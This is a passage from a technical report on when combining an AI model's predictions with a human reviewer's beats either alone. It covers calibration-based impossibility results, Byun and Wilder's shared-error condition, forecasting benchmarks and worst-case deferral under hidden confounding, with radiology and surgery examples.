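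Following the more confident party means calling every scan healthy, which misses all six cancers and scores 58 out of 64, or 90.6%. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers because the average never exceeds 0.35. An ordinary deferral rule, under which the model keeps the scans it rates at 0.1 or below or at 0.9 or above and sends the rest to the radiologist, also gives the same answers. The radiologist receives the five scans rated at 0.6 and clears them all, while the model keeps the three cancers that only the radiologist would have caught.

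The loss here is 1.6 percentage points. With 0.7 and 0.25 in place of 0.6 and 0.1, the same construction gives each party 83.9% and the more-confident rule 77.4%.

The radiologist's estimate of 0.1 is correct on average over the thirty scans, but it is badly wrong on each of the three where the model gives 0.6. A party that is calibrated overall may not stay calibrated once the cases are sorted by the other party's estimates, and a rule that chooses between the parties sorts them that way.

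### How the proof works

Peng and colleagues show how to build such a population for any strategy C that does not stick to one party. For each party k, there must be some combination of probabilities (p₁, …, p_n) at which C overrules k. Suppose that C answers no there. (If it answers yes, swap cancer and healthy in what follows.)

The population has n + 1 kinds of case, numbered 0 to n. Kind 0 is cancer and every other kind is healthy. Party i gives the same probability, p_i, to kinds 0 and i, and identifies all the other kinds perfectly. For p_i to be calibrated, there must be (1 − p_i)/p_i cases of kind i for every case of kind 0. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, these ratios are 2/3 and 9, so 3 scans of kind 0 require 2 of kind 1 and 27 of kind 2, as in the first three rows of the table.

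On kind 0 the parties give exactly the combination at which C answers no, so C is wrong on all of those cases. A party that also answers no there makes no other mistakes, so it is at least as accurate as C. A party that answers yes is right on kind 0 and wrong only on its own kind i. It answers yes because p_i is above one half, which means that kind 0 has more cases than kind i. That party is therefore strictly more accurate than C, and party k is one such party. (At exactly one half the two kinds are equally common, and the party still does at least as well as C.)

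So far C is strictly worse than party k and no better than any other party. The last step builds one such population for each k and mixes them in equal shares. Everyone stays calibrated in the mixture, and each accuracy is the average of its values in the parts, so C is strictly worse than every party. The last three rows of the table give the second population. A separate argument deals with inconsistent answers when p_k is one half.

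### What this means for a deferral rule

A rule that compares the model's stated confidence with the reviewer's is a strategy of this kind, since it always returns one party's answer. So is a rule based on the model's confidence alone. Calibration by itself therefore cannot justify either rule.

The theorem does not cast doubt on the Dutch screening result described earlier, because that team set its thresholds on past exams with known outcomes. It matters when another hospital copies the thresholds and knows only that its own model and radiologists are calibrated. Even then, it proves only that a bad population exists, not how likely one is. Peng and colleagues do cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which most studies of human-AI teams found no gain over the better party alone, though people's biases may account for part of that.

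*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that people are also seldom calibrated. The theorem still holds without the assumption that they are, because dropping it only enlarges the uncertainty set. The paper analyzes what a deferral rule needs instead. Passing a case to one party leaves that party's calibration intact, but the rule itself must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases on which each party is better. The more expert the human, the finer this calibration must be, and it becomes unattainable if the human relies on information the system cannot observe. At the other extreme, a system that fully understood every member of the team could make the predictions itself.

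### Certainty, coin tosses and other measures of success

The theorem allows an exception when one party is certain. A calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is right in every such case, whatever anyone else predicts. A reliable rule can therefore follow the model except where the radiologist is certain. In the table, this removes the model's two false alarms and brings the team to 61 correct out of 64, or 95.3%, better than either party alone. In the published 2025 version, Peng and colleagues mention line calls in tennis, where officials sometimes leave the clear cases to a machine.

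A probability of 0.95 does not count as certainty, and no finite record can prove that somebody is never wrong. But letting a nearly certain reviewer overrule the model can do only limited harm. Suppose a radiologist overrules the model only when at least 99% sure, and is that sure on a fifth of all scans. If the radiologist is calibrated, at most 1% of those decisions are wrong, so the team's accuracy can fall at most 0.2 percentage points below the model's alone. This rule isn't reliable in the strict sense, but many hospitals would presumably accept it.

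Tossing a coin on each case to decide which party to follow also gets around the theorem. Expected accuracy is then the average of the two accuracies, so it is never below the lower one or above the higher one. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) studies equally good advisers whose individual accuracy is known but whose correlation is not. Following one at random is maximin, and with enough advisers it is also the only minimax regret rule.

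Knowing how good each party is does not change much. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) assumes the decision maker knows everything about each source separately but nothing about how the sources are correlated. With two states and two actions, no rule, even a randomised one, can guarantee more than the best single source achieves. If one source is strictly best and no signal ever rules out a state, only rules that ignore the other sources achieve that guarantee. In the paper's example, a treatment helps Covid patients and harms flu patients. Treating those who cough guarantees an average payoff of 8.5, treating those without fever guarantees 6.5, and no rule that uses both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5. A hospital with separate accuracy figures for its model and its radiologist can therefore choose the better one, but from those figures alone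 it cannot guarantee a better result by combining the two.

Using minimax regret does not avoid the impossibility in general. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) includes a case where two experts always forecast one half, although their private signals together reveal the answer. Compared with someone who sees both signals, any way of combining the forecasts has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4, and always answering one half already achieves that bound.

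The restriction to yes-or-no decisions matters more. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to more than two classes. In the setting of de Oliveira and colleagues, combining sources helps once there are more actions. For example, doctors might also be able to give a second treatment, aimed at flu. Using cough to decide on one treatment and fever to decide on the other then guarantees 17, while using either symptom alone guarantees 15.

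The result also depends on measuring loss by the number of errors. Under squared error, the average of two probabilities never does worse than the worse of the two. On the 64 scans, the average has a total squared error of 3.03, while the model and the radiologist each have 3.90. The average is the better forecast but still leads to worse decisions, because rounding at one half classifies every 0.35 as "healthy".

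### Learning how the errors coincide

Peng and colleagues identify two further conditions under which combining works. One is independence. In Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote is more accurate than any single juror if the jurors err independently and are each right more than half the time. For two calibrated parties whose signals are independent given the truth, and a known share q of positive cases, Bayes' rule gives the correct combined probability:

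(1 − q)p₁p₂ / [(1 − q)p₁p₂ + q(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

On the 64 scans, q is 6/64, and the formula combines 0.6 and 0.1 into 0.62. It classifies every scan correctly. But a model and a radiologist who read the same image have no reason to err independently, and the formula does badly on some populations. In one population of 619 scans, q and both probabilities are the same as before, but 0.6 and 0.1 occur together only on healthy scans. The model and the radiologist each make 20 mistakes there, and the formula makes 36.

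The other condition is data on how the parties behave together, such as the training records used in learning to defer. Peng and colleagues think their theorem suggests that any guarantee requires such data.

Guo and colleagues show that less information can be enough. Their decision-maker has no outcomes, but knows that the forecasters are calibrated and how often each combination of forecasts occurs. In the table, this is enough to diagnose every scan. A forecast of 0 from either party means that the scan is healthy, and the reviewer gives a 0 to two of the five scans that the model puts at 0.6. Because the model is calibrated, three of those five must be cancers, so the other three scans are all cancers.

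This kind of deduction also works when no forecast is certain. In Guo and colleagues' example, one forecaster gives a 2/3 chance of rain in the last third of a period and 1/3 before that, while the other gives 2/3 in the first third and 1/3 afterwards. Because both are calibrated, it rains on 2/3 of days in the first and last thirds. The first forecaster's 1/3 must be the average over the first and middle thirds, so it never rains in the middle third. Acting on both forecasts is right on 7/9 of days, compared with 2/3 for either forecaster alone.

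The constraints usually leave several possibilities open, so Guo and colleagues use a linear program to find the maximin rule over all of them. With exact calibration, this rule guarantees at least as much as the best single forecaster, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to any calibration error. This does not contradict the theorem, because the rule changes with the observed frequencies, whereas Peng and colleagues' strategy is fixed in advance. Someone still has to check calibration against outcomes, but can do so for each party separately. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) studies the related problem of finding a combined forecaster that is provably more informative than a chosen one, again without access to the true probabilities.

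*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) also lets the two parties communicate, with a doctor and a model taking turns revising their predictions. Each must be calibrated even among cases where the other's last message was the same, which is the property that fails in the table. After at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, their predictions are then within ε of each other on all but a share δ of cases, and on those cases where they agree, their final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's first ones. With both ε and δ at 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds, or 100 if they exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. The paper shows how to convert any model to meet the calibration condition, using the outcomes that arrive after each case, but the doctor has to meet it too. The doctor must also take part in every case, which loses the time that deferral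 was supposed to save. Byun and Wilder instead ask what correlation between the two parties' errors would be enough to restore a guarantee.

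## A partner of unknown quality: rules that never do worse than working alone

In Byun and Wilder's model, a person has to estimate a quantity θ, such as the effect that a planned experiment will find. The person has their own forecast and knows how good it is. An AI system offers a second forecast of unknown quality. Byun and Wilder look for a way of using the AI's forecast that dominates the baseline of working alone.

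In the paper, the human is unsure of the AI. Deferral to an unknown reviewer reverses these roles, but the algebra is the same, so the result applies there too.

### The part of the second forecast that is new

Write φ_H for the human's forecast and φ_AI for the AI's. In the basic model, θ and the two forecasts each average zero and jointly follow a normal distribution. The human's forecast is scaled so that φ_H is itself the best estimate of θ from the human's information. The decision-maker knows every variance and covariance except

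s = Cov(θ, φ_AI)

which measures how strongly the AI's forecast rises and falls with the truth. The uncertainty set is a range of values for s, and δ is the lowest value in it.

Byun and Wilder treat only s as unknown because the other figures are easy to obtain. A scientist can find c = Cov(φ_H, φ_AI) by asking a language model to forecast hundreds of experiments and comparing the answers with their own expectations, but learning s requires running the experiments.

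Some of what the AI forecasts is predictable from the human's forecast. Removing that part leaves the residual:

r = φ_AI − [c / Var(φ_H)] φ_H

The combined forecast is φ_H + b·r, with a weight b that the decision-maker has to choose. Because r is uncorrelated with φ_H, the change in mean squared error compared with working alone is

b² Var(r) − 2b Cov(r, θ)

and the scaling of φ_H makes Cov(r, θ) equal to s − c. The first term is the cost of adding a noisy quantity to a good forecast, and the second is the benefit if that quantity carries news about θ. For a positive weight, the benefit exceeds the cost when b is below 2(s − c)/Var(r).

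The decision-maker doesn't know s, but can use its lowest value. If δ is greater than c, the weight b = (δ − c)/Var(r) lowers the error for every member of the set, by at least

(δ − c)² / Var(r)

If δ is not greater than c, every positive weight makes the forecast worse for some member of the set. A negative weight avoids this only if the whole range of s lies below c. So the person can be sure of a gain only when every possible value of s is on the same side of c.

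### The condition on shared errors

Byun and Wilder state their condition in terms of errors. Two forecasts can move together because both follow the truth or because both make the same mistakes. The covariance c is the sum of these two parts:

c = Cov(φ_H, φ_AI | θ) + [Var(φ_H) / Var(θ)] s

The first term is the covariance that remains when θ is held fixed, so it measures shared error. Let γ be its largest value over the uncertainty set. Since c is known, a smaller s leaves more of it to be explained by shared error, so γ occurs where s equals δ. Substituting this into δ > c, and using the fact that Var(φ_H)/Var(θ) equals 1 − Var(φ_H | θ)/Var(φ_H), gives the condition in the paper:

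γ < δ · Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

The ratio on the right is the share of the variation in θ that the human's forecast leaves unexplained. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is at most zero, and any positive δ is enough. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better or the human worse to make up for it. Byun and Wilder interpret the case of a worse human as a move towards automation, because the human's own weakness leads them to rely on the AI.

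Their formula for the guaranteed gain is

[δ · Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H) − γ]² / Var(φ_AI)

The bracket equals δ − c. The denominator is Var(φ_AI) because this formula is for rules that add a multiple of the AI's whole forecast. Adding a multiple of the residual does at least as well, since Var(r) is never larger than Var(φ_AI).

Suppose the human's forecast explains 80% of the variation in θ, so the ratio is 0.2, and the decision-maker is confident that s is at least 0.5. Then γ has to be below 0.1. The table shows this case with the variances of θ and of the AI's forecast both set to 1. The human working alone has a mean squared error of 0.2.

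| Largest shared-error covariance γ | Error correlation at that point | Covariance of the two forecasts c | Guaranteed error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.29 | 0.30 | 0.155 | 22.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.188 | 6.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.197 | 1.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.200 | none |

The gain shrinks with the square of the margin, so most of it disappears well before the limit. If the human explains only half of the variation, γ could be as high as 0.25.

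This depends on δ, which the decision-maker cannot learn by comparing the two sets of forecasts. The known variances and covariances confine s to an interval, but c is always at its centre. In the third row of the table, that interval runs from 0.06 to 0.84, with c at 0.45. The decision-maker therefore needs some evidence about the truth, perhaps the AI's record on similar questions. Calibration would be enough, because the covariance of a calibrated forecast with the truth equals the forecast's variance.

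In the reverse problem, only the correlation is unknown. De Oliveira and colleagues show that knowing two people have the same evidence doesn't narrow it down. Every possible pattern of correlation can arise from a common origin, so the covariance c has to be measured.

### When the distribution is known

If the decision-maker knows s exactly, the second forecast helps unless s equals c. When c is 0.45, the best weight is small and positive if s is 0.5, and small and negative if s is 0.4. Both lower the error by the same amount. But if the decision-maker knows only that s lies between 0.4 and 0.5, no fixed weight other than zero is safe across that range.

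In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) generalize the known case. They define the marginal value of an AI signal as the reduction in expected loss when a person uses it optimally alongside what they already know. This value is never negative, because the person can ignore the signal. The paper then considers people who use the signal badly. Under correlation neglect, which experiments have documented, a person treats the AI's advice as independent of their own information when the two rest partly on the same facts, and so counts those facts twice.

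With the numbers in the table, suppose s is exactly 0.5 and the shared-error covariance is 0.08, which is still within the limit of 0.1. The right weight would lower the error slightly, from 0.2 to 0.1994. Someone who assumes that the errors are independent gives the AI too much weight, which raises their error to 0.206.

How much this matters depends on how much of the AI's information the human already has. When the overlap is small, Amin and colleagues find that even people who neglect the correlation gain from the AI. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a strong enough one helps. At high overlap, giving them the AI's advice is never the best option, so the human should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. It is therefore right to withhold a weak AI's advice from people who neglect the correlation when the overlap is intermediate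 or high, and Byun and Wilder's condition can lead even a careful but uncertain user to ignore that advice.

### Swapping the roles

The extension to a reviewer of unknown quality is this report's own. The model's forecast becomes the baseline, and its relation to the truth is known because its developer has tested it on cases with known outcomes. The second forecast comes from a radiologist whose covariance with the truth lies somewhere in a range. The derivation doesn't depend on who produced which forecast, so the same condition applies here. The radiologist's lowest plausible covariance with the truth must exceed the covariance between the radiologist's forecasts and the model's.

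A hospital can measure that second covariance without biopsies. It needs the new radiologist's probabilities on scans the model has also scored, which a few weeks of ordinary work might supply. Until then, c is uncertain too, and the condition has to hold for every plausible pair of values. Byun and Wilder expect guarantees to become harder to obtain when more entries of the covariance matrix are uncertain.

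Unlike an error profile, the condition compares two figures for the whole population of cases. The hospital could apply it to each kind of scan, but would then need a separate δ for each.

Some hospitals might prefer to put a prior on the radiologist's quality. Byun and Wilder note that their framework allows this, because averaging over s under the prior gives a single prediction of θ for each pair of forecasts. The decision-maker then only has to consider the worst case among the predictions that different reasonable priors would give.

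### Overruling a yes-or-no decision

A weighted average suits numerical forecasts, but most deferred cases require a decision. Byun and Wilder's second problem is whether to go ahead with a project, such as an experiment. The project costs p₀, which is between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if θ reaches a threshold τ. A person working alone goes ahead if the probability of success given φ_H is at least p₀.

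An encouraging residual r can raise the estimate to φ_H + b·r and still lower the chance of success, because it also makes the estimate more precise. When the estimate is below τ, success depends on θ turning out higher than expected, and more precision makes that less likely.

Byun and Wilder deal with this by bounding the chance of success over the whole uncertainty set. Their rule has three parts:

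- go ahead if the lower bound is at least p₀;
- hold back if the upper bound is at most p₀;
- otherwise do whatever the person would have done alone.

The rule computes the lower bound only when the residual is zero or positive and the cautious estimate φ_H + b·r is at least τ. It computes the upper bound only when the residual is negative and the estimate is below τ. Otherwise it sets the bounds to 0 and 1, so the person's own decision stands. When the rule overrules the person, the change does no harm under every member of the set, so expected utility cannot fall for any member, and it rises for every member with s above δ. The same proof covers positively correlated errors, as long as γ is below its limit.

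In the first row of the table, τ = 0 and p₀ = 0.3, and the person working alone goes ahead when φ_H is at least −0.23. If φ_H is −0.20, the rule stops the project when the residual is below −0.15, which happens in about 44% of such cases. If φ_H is −0.25, the rule allows the project only when the residual is at least 1.11, which happens in about 12% of such cases. The rule is also more cautious than agreement among the members of the set requires. When φ_H is −0.24 and the residual is 0.6, the chance of success is above 39% under every member of the set, but the rule still stops the project because the cautious estimate is slightly below zero.

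It can also reject a project that both parties would approve. With the same numbers, suppose the human's forecast is −0.2 and the AI's is −0.5. Each alone implies a chance of success above 30%, whatever the value of s. Together they imply a chance below 30% for every member of the set, because both forecasts are mildly discouraging and their errors tend to offset each other. By contrast, De Oliveira and colleagues find that when the correlation is unknown and there are two possible states of the world, some maximin strategy always follows a unanimous recommendation. A hospital that knows how its model's and radiologist's errors are correlated may therefore have good reason to depart from a recommendation they share.

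This rule is close to deferral if the roles are swapped, so that the model decides by default and the reviewer's opinion prevails only when that is safe. But a deferral rule has to choose using x alone, before the reviewer has looked at the case, while computing r here requires the reviewer's forecast. The rule therefore improves decisions, but the reviewer saves no reading time.

The rule suggests which cases to send to the reviewer, although the paper doesn't take this step. If the model's forecast is −1 in the example, only a residual above 4.4 would change the decision, which happens less than once in half a million cases. Skipping such a review loses almost nothing. When the forecast is near the threshold, a review often changes the decision. The model could therefore defer when the expected benefit of an override is worth the reviewer's time, and then apply Byun and Wilder's rule to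 the reviewer's answer.

### Without normal distributions

For squared error, the test δ > c depends little on the assumption of normality. The formula for the change in error uses only variances and covariances, so it holds for any distribution where these are finite, provided the baseline is the person's best linear forecast. Normality ensures that this linear forecast is the person's best forecast of any kind, and that no nonlinear combination of the two signals would do better across the set.

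Byun and Wilder extend the result to people whose best forecast is not linear. Each signal is now an increasing function of the truth plus an error that is independent of the truth:

φ_H = f(θ) + ε_H and φ_AI = g(θ) + ε_AI

They assume that the slope of g is at least some k > 0 everywhere, so the AI responds to every change in θ, and that the AI's expected error never rises as the human's error rises. The second assumption replaces negative correlation. The new residual is φ_AI minus its expected value given φ_H, and its covariance with θ is at least k times the average variance of θ that remains once φ_H is known.

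For a fixed human forecast φ_H, if θ is higher than usual, the human's error must be lower than usual. The AI's signal then rises, both because it follows θ and because its own error tends to be higher when the human's is lower. The residual therefore tends to move in the same direction as θ, so a small positive weight on it lowers the squared error for every member of the set. The extension does not cover positively correlated errors or yes-or-no decisions.

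### Simulated forecasters

Byun and Wilder first tested their rules on simulated data, with 10,000 cases for evaluation. They estimated s − c from another 500 cases with known outcomes, halved the estimate for safety, and fell back on the human's forecast when the estimate was not positive. So in these simulations they had an imprecise estimate of the covariance, which is an easier problem than having no outcomes at all.

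Using half the best weight still achieves three quarters of the possible gain, and it does no harm as long as the true value of s − c is more than a quarter of the estimate.

The gains were largest when the errors were negatively correlated, and they shrank as the correlation rose. In another run, Byun and Wilder fixed the correlation at 0.8 and varied the noise in the human's signal. They report that the robust rule helped only once the human was noisier than the AI. By the formula, a gain is possible here as soon as the human's noise exceeds the correlation times the AI's noise, which is 1.2 when the AI's noise is 1.5. But when the two are equally noisy, the gain is still less than 1% of the error. The simulated yes-or-no decisions showed the same pattern.

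### Forecasts of real events

The first real test uses *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to compare language models with people. Its questions come from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and regularly updated datasets. One question template is whether the number of protests in a country will rise by at least 10%. The human experts are superforecasters, people with a consistently good record in forecasting tournaments. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

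In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model, but the gap has since narrowed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, finds the system's accuracy indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on versions of the same benchmark. Equal accuracy doesn't determine whether the two are worth combining, because a better AI raises s but may also raise c.

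Byun and Wilder had GPT-5 answer 181 questions that had 7,383 expert forecasts. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963. After calibration, the human forecasts had an error of 0.154, the same as the robust combination, so adding the model did not reduce the error.

The second test uses forecasts of effect sizes in 43 survey experiments from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS). Here the error correlation with GPT-5-mini was only 0.216. The calibrated human forecasts had an error of 0.00524, and the robust combination lowered it by 2.7%, to 0.00510.

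Byun and Wilder then tried to lower the correlation by changing the prompt. The table shows the prompts they report for both datasets.

| Prompt | ForecastBench: error correlation | ForecastBench: combined error | TESS: error correlation | TESS: combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.00510 |
| Predict the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.154 | 0.175 | 0.00520 |
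| Contrarian | 0.498 | 0.153 | −0.338 | 0.00490 |
| Reason differently from a first attempt | 0.966 | 0.154 | 0.213 | 0.00519 |
| Human forecast alone, calibrated | – | 0.154 | – | 0.00524 |

In the contrarian prompt, Byun and Wilder asked the model for an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On TESS, this made the correlation negative and reduced the combined error to 0.00490, 6.5% below the error of the human forecasts alone. None of the other 11 combinations of prompt and dataset produced a negative correlation. On ForecastBench, they also tried giving the model human reasoning to depart from and, in a separate variant, telling it to ignore the background information. The correlation stayed above 0.96 in both variants.

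On TESS, the contrarian model was the more useful partner even though it was a worse forecaster by itself. Its error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, against 0.0104 for the uncalibrated human forecasts. Raw error is a poor guide to usefulness here, partly because it penalises a forecast for being on the wrong scale, which the weight b can correct. Scale is a known problem with such forecasts. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, the published version of the study that collected the TESS forecasts, covers 70 experiments and finds GPT-4's predictions about as accurate as pooled human forecasts but systematically too large.

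The TESS gain is small, based on 43 studies, and reported without a margin of error. The ordinary prompt produced about two fifths of that gain, despite the positive correlation. The error-correcting prompt lowered the correlation slightly but produced a smaller gain than the ordinary prompt, so the correlation alone is not enough to tell which prompt gives the larger gain.

The ForecastBench figures need more caution. Before calibration, the experts' error was 0.514, about twice the error from always answering 50%, although the same forecasters had beaten every model in 2024. Asking GPT-5 for an unreasonable answer cut its error from 0.451 to 0.216. Both results would make sense if some outcomes in the data were reversed, but the paper doesn't explain them.

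The correlation of 0.963 is also hard to interpret. Byun and Wilder's prompts define the human error as the outcome minus the forecast. On a yes-or-no question, that error depends heavily on the outcome, since any hedged forecast is too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. If two forecasters know nothing and answer 50% give or take ten points, independently at random, and half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.96. Yet they share no mistakes in the sense of γ, which holds the outcome fixed. The combined error did not fall, which is better evidence that GPT-5 added nothing.

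In a last experiment, Byun and Wilder tested whether the relationship between human and model forecasts carries over from one subject to another. They fitted a linear combination of the two on all topics but one, applied it to the remaining topic, and compared it with a combination fitted on that topic itself. The combination fitted on other topics did worse in seven of the ten TESS topics. For studies of race and ethnicity, its error was nearly seven times as high (0.00262 against 0.00039). On ForecastBench, it did better on two of the four topics, including questions about prices, perhaps because it was fitted on more data.

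A warning that doesn't depend on outcomes would help. Byun and Wilder checked whether c divided by the variance of the AI's forecasts, which anyone can compute before outcomes are known, changed on the topics where the borrowed weights failed. It sometimes did on ForecastBench, but showed no consistent pattern on TESS. A hospital that takes its δ from one department's records would therefore need some confirmed diagnoses from another department before relying on that value there.

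## Reviewers known only from past records: hidden information and worst-case routing

A hospital that needs bounds on its doctors' accuracy will usually use its past records. Those records have two gaps that more data cannot fill. They contain an outcome only for the action taken, and whoever took it may have known things that nobody wrote down.

### What past decisions reveal about a reviewer

Breast screening has the first gap, because usually only the women the radiologist recalls get further tests. Suppose a radiologist read 1,000 scans, recalled 100 women and found 30 cancers. The radiologist was right about 30 of the recalls and could have been right about anywhere from none to all of the 900 cleared scans, so the accuracy is between 3% and 93%. Statisticians call a quantity like this partially identified, because the data only narrow it to a range.

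A comparison with a model can be much more precise. Suppose the model would also recall 100 of these women, 60 of them the same ones. The 860 scans that both would clear don't affect the comparison, because the model and the radiologist are either both right or both wrong on each. Of the 40 women whom only the radiologist recalled, 5 had cancer, so the model was right on 35 and the radiologist on 5. We don't know how many of the 40 women whom only the model would recall had cancer. The model's lead is therefore 30 scans, plus or minus 40, which is between −1 and +7 percentage points. Bounding the two accuracies separately and subtracting would give a range of −87 to +93 points.

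Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, developed this way of bounding the difference directly. They used it to compare an algorithm alone with physicians who saw its risk score, on about 48,000 synthetic records based on real data on enrolment in a care programme for high-risk patients. One measure was the share of rejected patients who didn't need the programme. On that measure, the direct bounds showed that the algorithm alone did worse in every group except White patients under 65, while the separate bounds were conclusive only for patients aged 65 and over.

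Comparing reviewers also helps if cases reach them at random. Suppose one radiologist finds 30 cancers per 1,000 scans and a colleague finds 35. Chance variation aside, the first must have missed at least 5 of every 35 cancers, or one in seven. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists random assignment as one of the conditions that can tighten such bounds. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), differences in how decision-makers use the recorded facts help tighten the bounds, but finding an exact value requires that they use the unrecorded facts in the same way.

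Unrecorded facts are the second gap. Take a group of patients who look alike in the records, though half are sturdy and half are frail. Their doctors can see the difference. They operate on two thirds of the sturdy patients and one third of the frail ones, and give the rest drugs. The (invented) complication rates are:

| | Surgery | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy patients | 10% | 20% |
| Frail patients | 40% | 30% |
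| Average in the records | 20% | 26.7% |
| If everyone had this treatment | 25% | 25% |

Surgery looks better in the records only because less frail patients got it. An algorithm trained on those records would operate on everyone and have a complication rate of 25%. The doctors' rate is lower, at 23.3%, because they often match the treatment to the patient. Frailty is a hidden confounder, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the data. The algorithm can't account for it, which is a good reason to ask the doctors.

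### Worst-case routing

Gao and Yin proposed a deferral method for this situation in 2023 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2025. Later papers call it ConfHAI. It jointly trains the deferral rule r(x), also called the router, and the algorithmic policy π(t | x), which is the probability that the algorithm chooses treatment t when it keeps the case.

Let T be the treatment in the record, and let Y be 1 if a complication followed and 0 if not. The team's risk is then

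R(r, π) = E[r(x) Y + (1 − r(x)) π(T | x) W Y]

When a case is deferred, the method assumes that the doctor will do what the doctor in the record did, so it uses the recorded outcome unchanged. In other cases, a record is informative only if the algorithm might choose the same treatment. The weight W is 1 divided by the probability that the patient would get the treatment they got. If that probability was one third, the patient represents three similar people, two of whom got other treatments.

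The difficulty is that the true probability depends on frailty. Write e(x) for the share of similar-looking patients who had surgery, which the records reveal, and e(x, u) for the true probability given the hidden factor u. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how far the odds can differ:

1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

Some papers write Λ for Γ. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the odds of surgery are 2 to 1 for sturdy patients, 1 to 2 for frail patients and 1 to 1 overall, so the true Γ is 2.

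The limit on the odds becomes a limit on each weight. If p is the estimated probability of the treatment the patient received, then

1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(1/p − 1)

The uncertainty set contains every choice of weights within these limits. For a given router r and policy π, the worst choice gives high weights to patients who had complications and low weights to the others. Training can alternate between finding these weights and adjusting r and π to lower the resulting risk.

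The next table applies this to operating on everyone in the example. In the third column, each patient's weight can take any value within its limits, and the weighted total is divided by the sum of the weights. The fourth column also requires the weights to average 2 among the patients who had surgery, as the true weights must.

| Γ | Limits on W | Complication rate, weights free | Complication rate, weights averaging 2 |
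|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 1.83 to 2.2 | 17.2% to 23.1% | 18.3% to 22% |
| 1.3 | 1.77 to 2.3 | 16.1% to 24.5% | 17.7% to 23% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 11.1% to 33.3% | 15% to 30% |
| 3 | 1.33 to 4 | 7.7% to 42.9% | 13.3% to 40% |

The worst-case rule defers these patients once the upper end passes the doctors' 23.3%, which happens at a Γ of about 1.22 with free weights and 1.33 with the extra condition. Free weights form a rectangular set, and as with the two radiologists, dropping a link between the unknowns makes the rule more cautious than necessary.

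With the link restored, the complication rate that the drug patients would have had under surgery can be at most Γ times the recorded 20%, where Γ is the strength of the hidden information. Operating on everyone can therefore be worse than leaving the choice to the doctors only if Γ exceeds the switching point, which is the ratio of the two recorded rates, 26.7/20.

### What the worst-case rule guarantees

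The router can defer every case, and the risk of doing so is the doctors' recorded average, which doesn't depend on the hidden weights. The rule with the lowest worst-case risk therefore does at least as well as the doctors alone for every member of the uncertainty set.

The guarantee against the algorithm alone is weaker. Because never deferring is also an option, the team's worst case is no worse than the best algorithm's, but the algorithm's actual results could still be better. Suppose there is a second, equally common group of patients, with recorded complication rates of 10% after surgery and 40% after drugs, and that doctors use both treatments equally often. At Γ = 2, with weights averaging 2, the rule defers the first group and operates on the second. The team's complication rate is then at most 19.2%, compared with 24.2% for the doctors alone and a worst case of 22.5% for operating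 on everyone. If there were no hidden confounding, however, guarding against it would raise the complication rate from 15%, the rate for operating on everyone, to 16.7%.

In the earlier example of a rectangular set of radiologists, maximin never deferred, because the reviewer's accuracy was uncertain. Here the algorithm's results are uncertain and the doctors' average is known, so extreme caution, meaning a large enough Γ, sends every patient to the doctors.

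These guarantees hold only if the assumed Γ is at least as large as the true value. When Γ is set too low, at 1.2, the rule operates on the whole first group and does worse than the doctors. The doctors must also treat deferred patients as they treated similar patients before. Both treatments must have occurred for every kind of patient, or the weights become unbounded. Finally, there must be enough data for the estimates to be close to the truth.

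That last condition is hard to meet. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, prove a guarantee of improvement over a baseline policy for a related method without deferral. Their formula adds a margin for sampling error to the estimated worst case. With a yes-or-no outcome, Γ = 2, 10,000 records and 95% confidence, that margin is 0.95 before adding the allowance for the policy's flexibility. No realistic improvement could exceed it, so the theorem describes what happens as data accumulate but cannot certify a rule at that sample size.

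### Tests with simulated doctors

Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, repeated Gao and Yin's simulation in ten trials, each with 2,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases. The true Γ was about 12, and they ran ConfHAI with assumed values from 1.01 to about 55. The lowest setting is close to ordinary deferral that ignores hidden information. ConfHAI beat the simulated human only when the assumed value was in a range around the true one, and it did noticeably worse than the human at many other values. A worst-case method without deferral showed the same pattern.

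The human in this simulation is unusually well informed. The hidden factor is whether treatment would help that particular patient. A Γ of 12 means that when the recorded odds are even, the human picks the better option about 92% of the time. Deferral would bring smaller gains with doctors who notice less.

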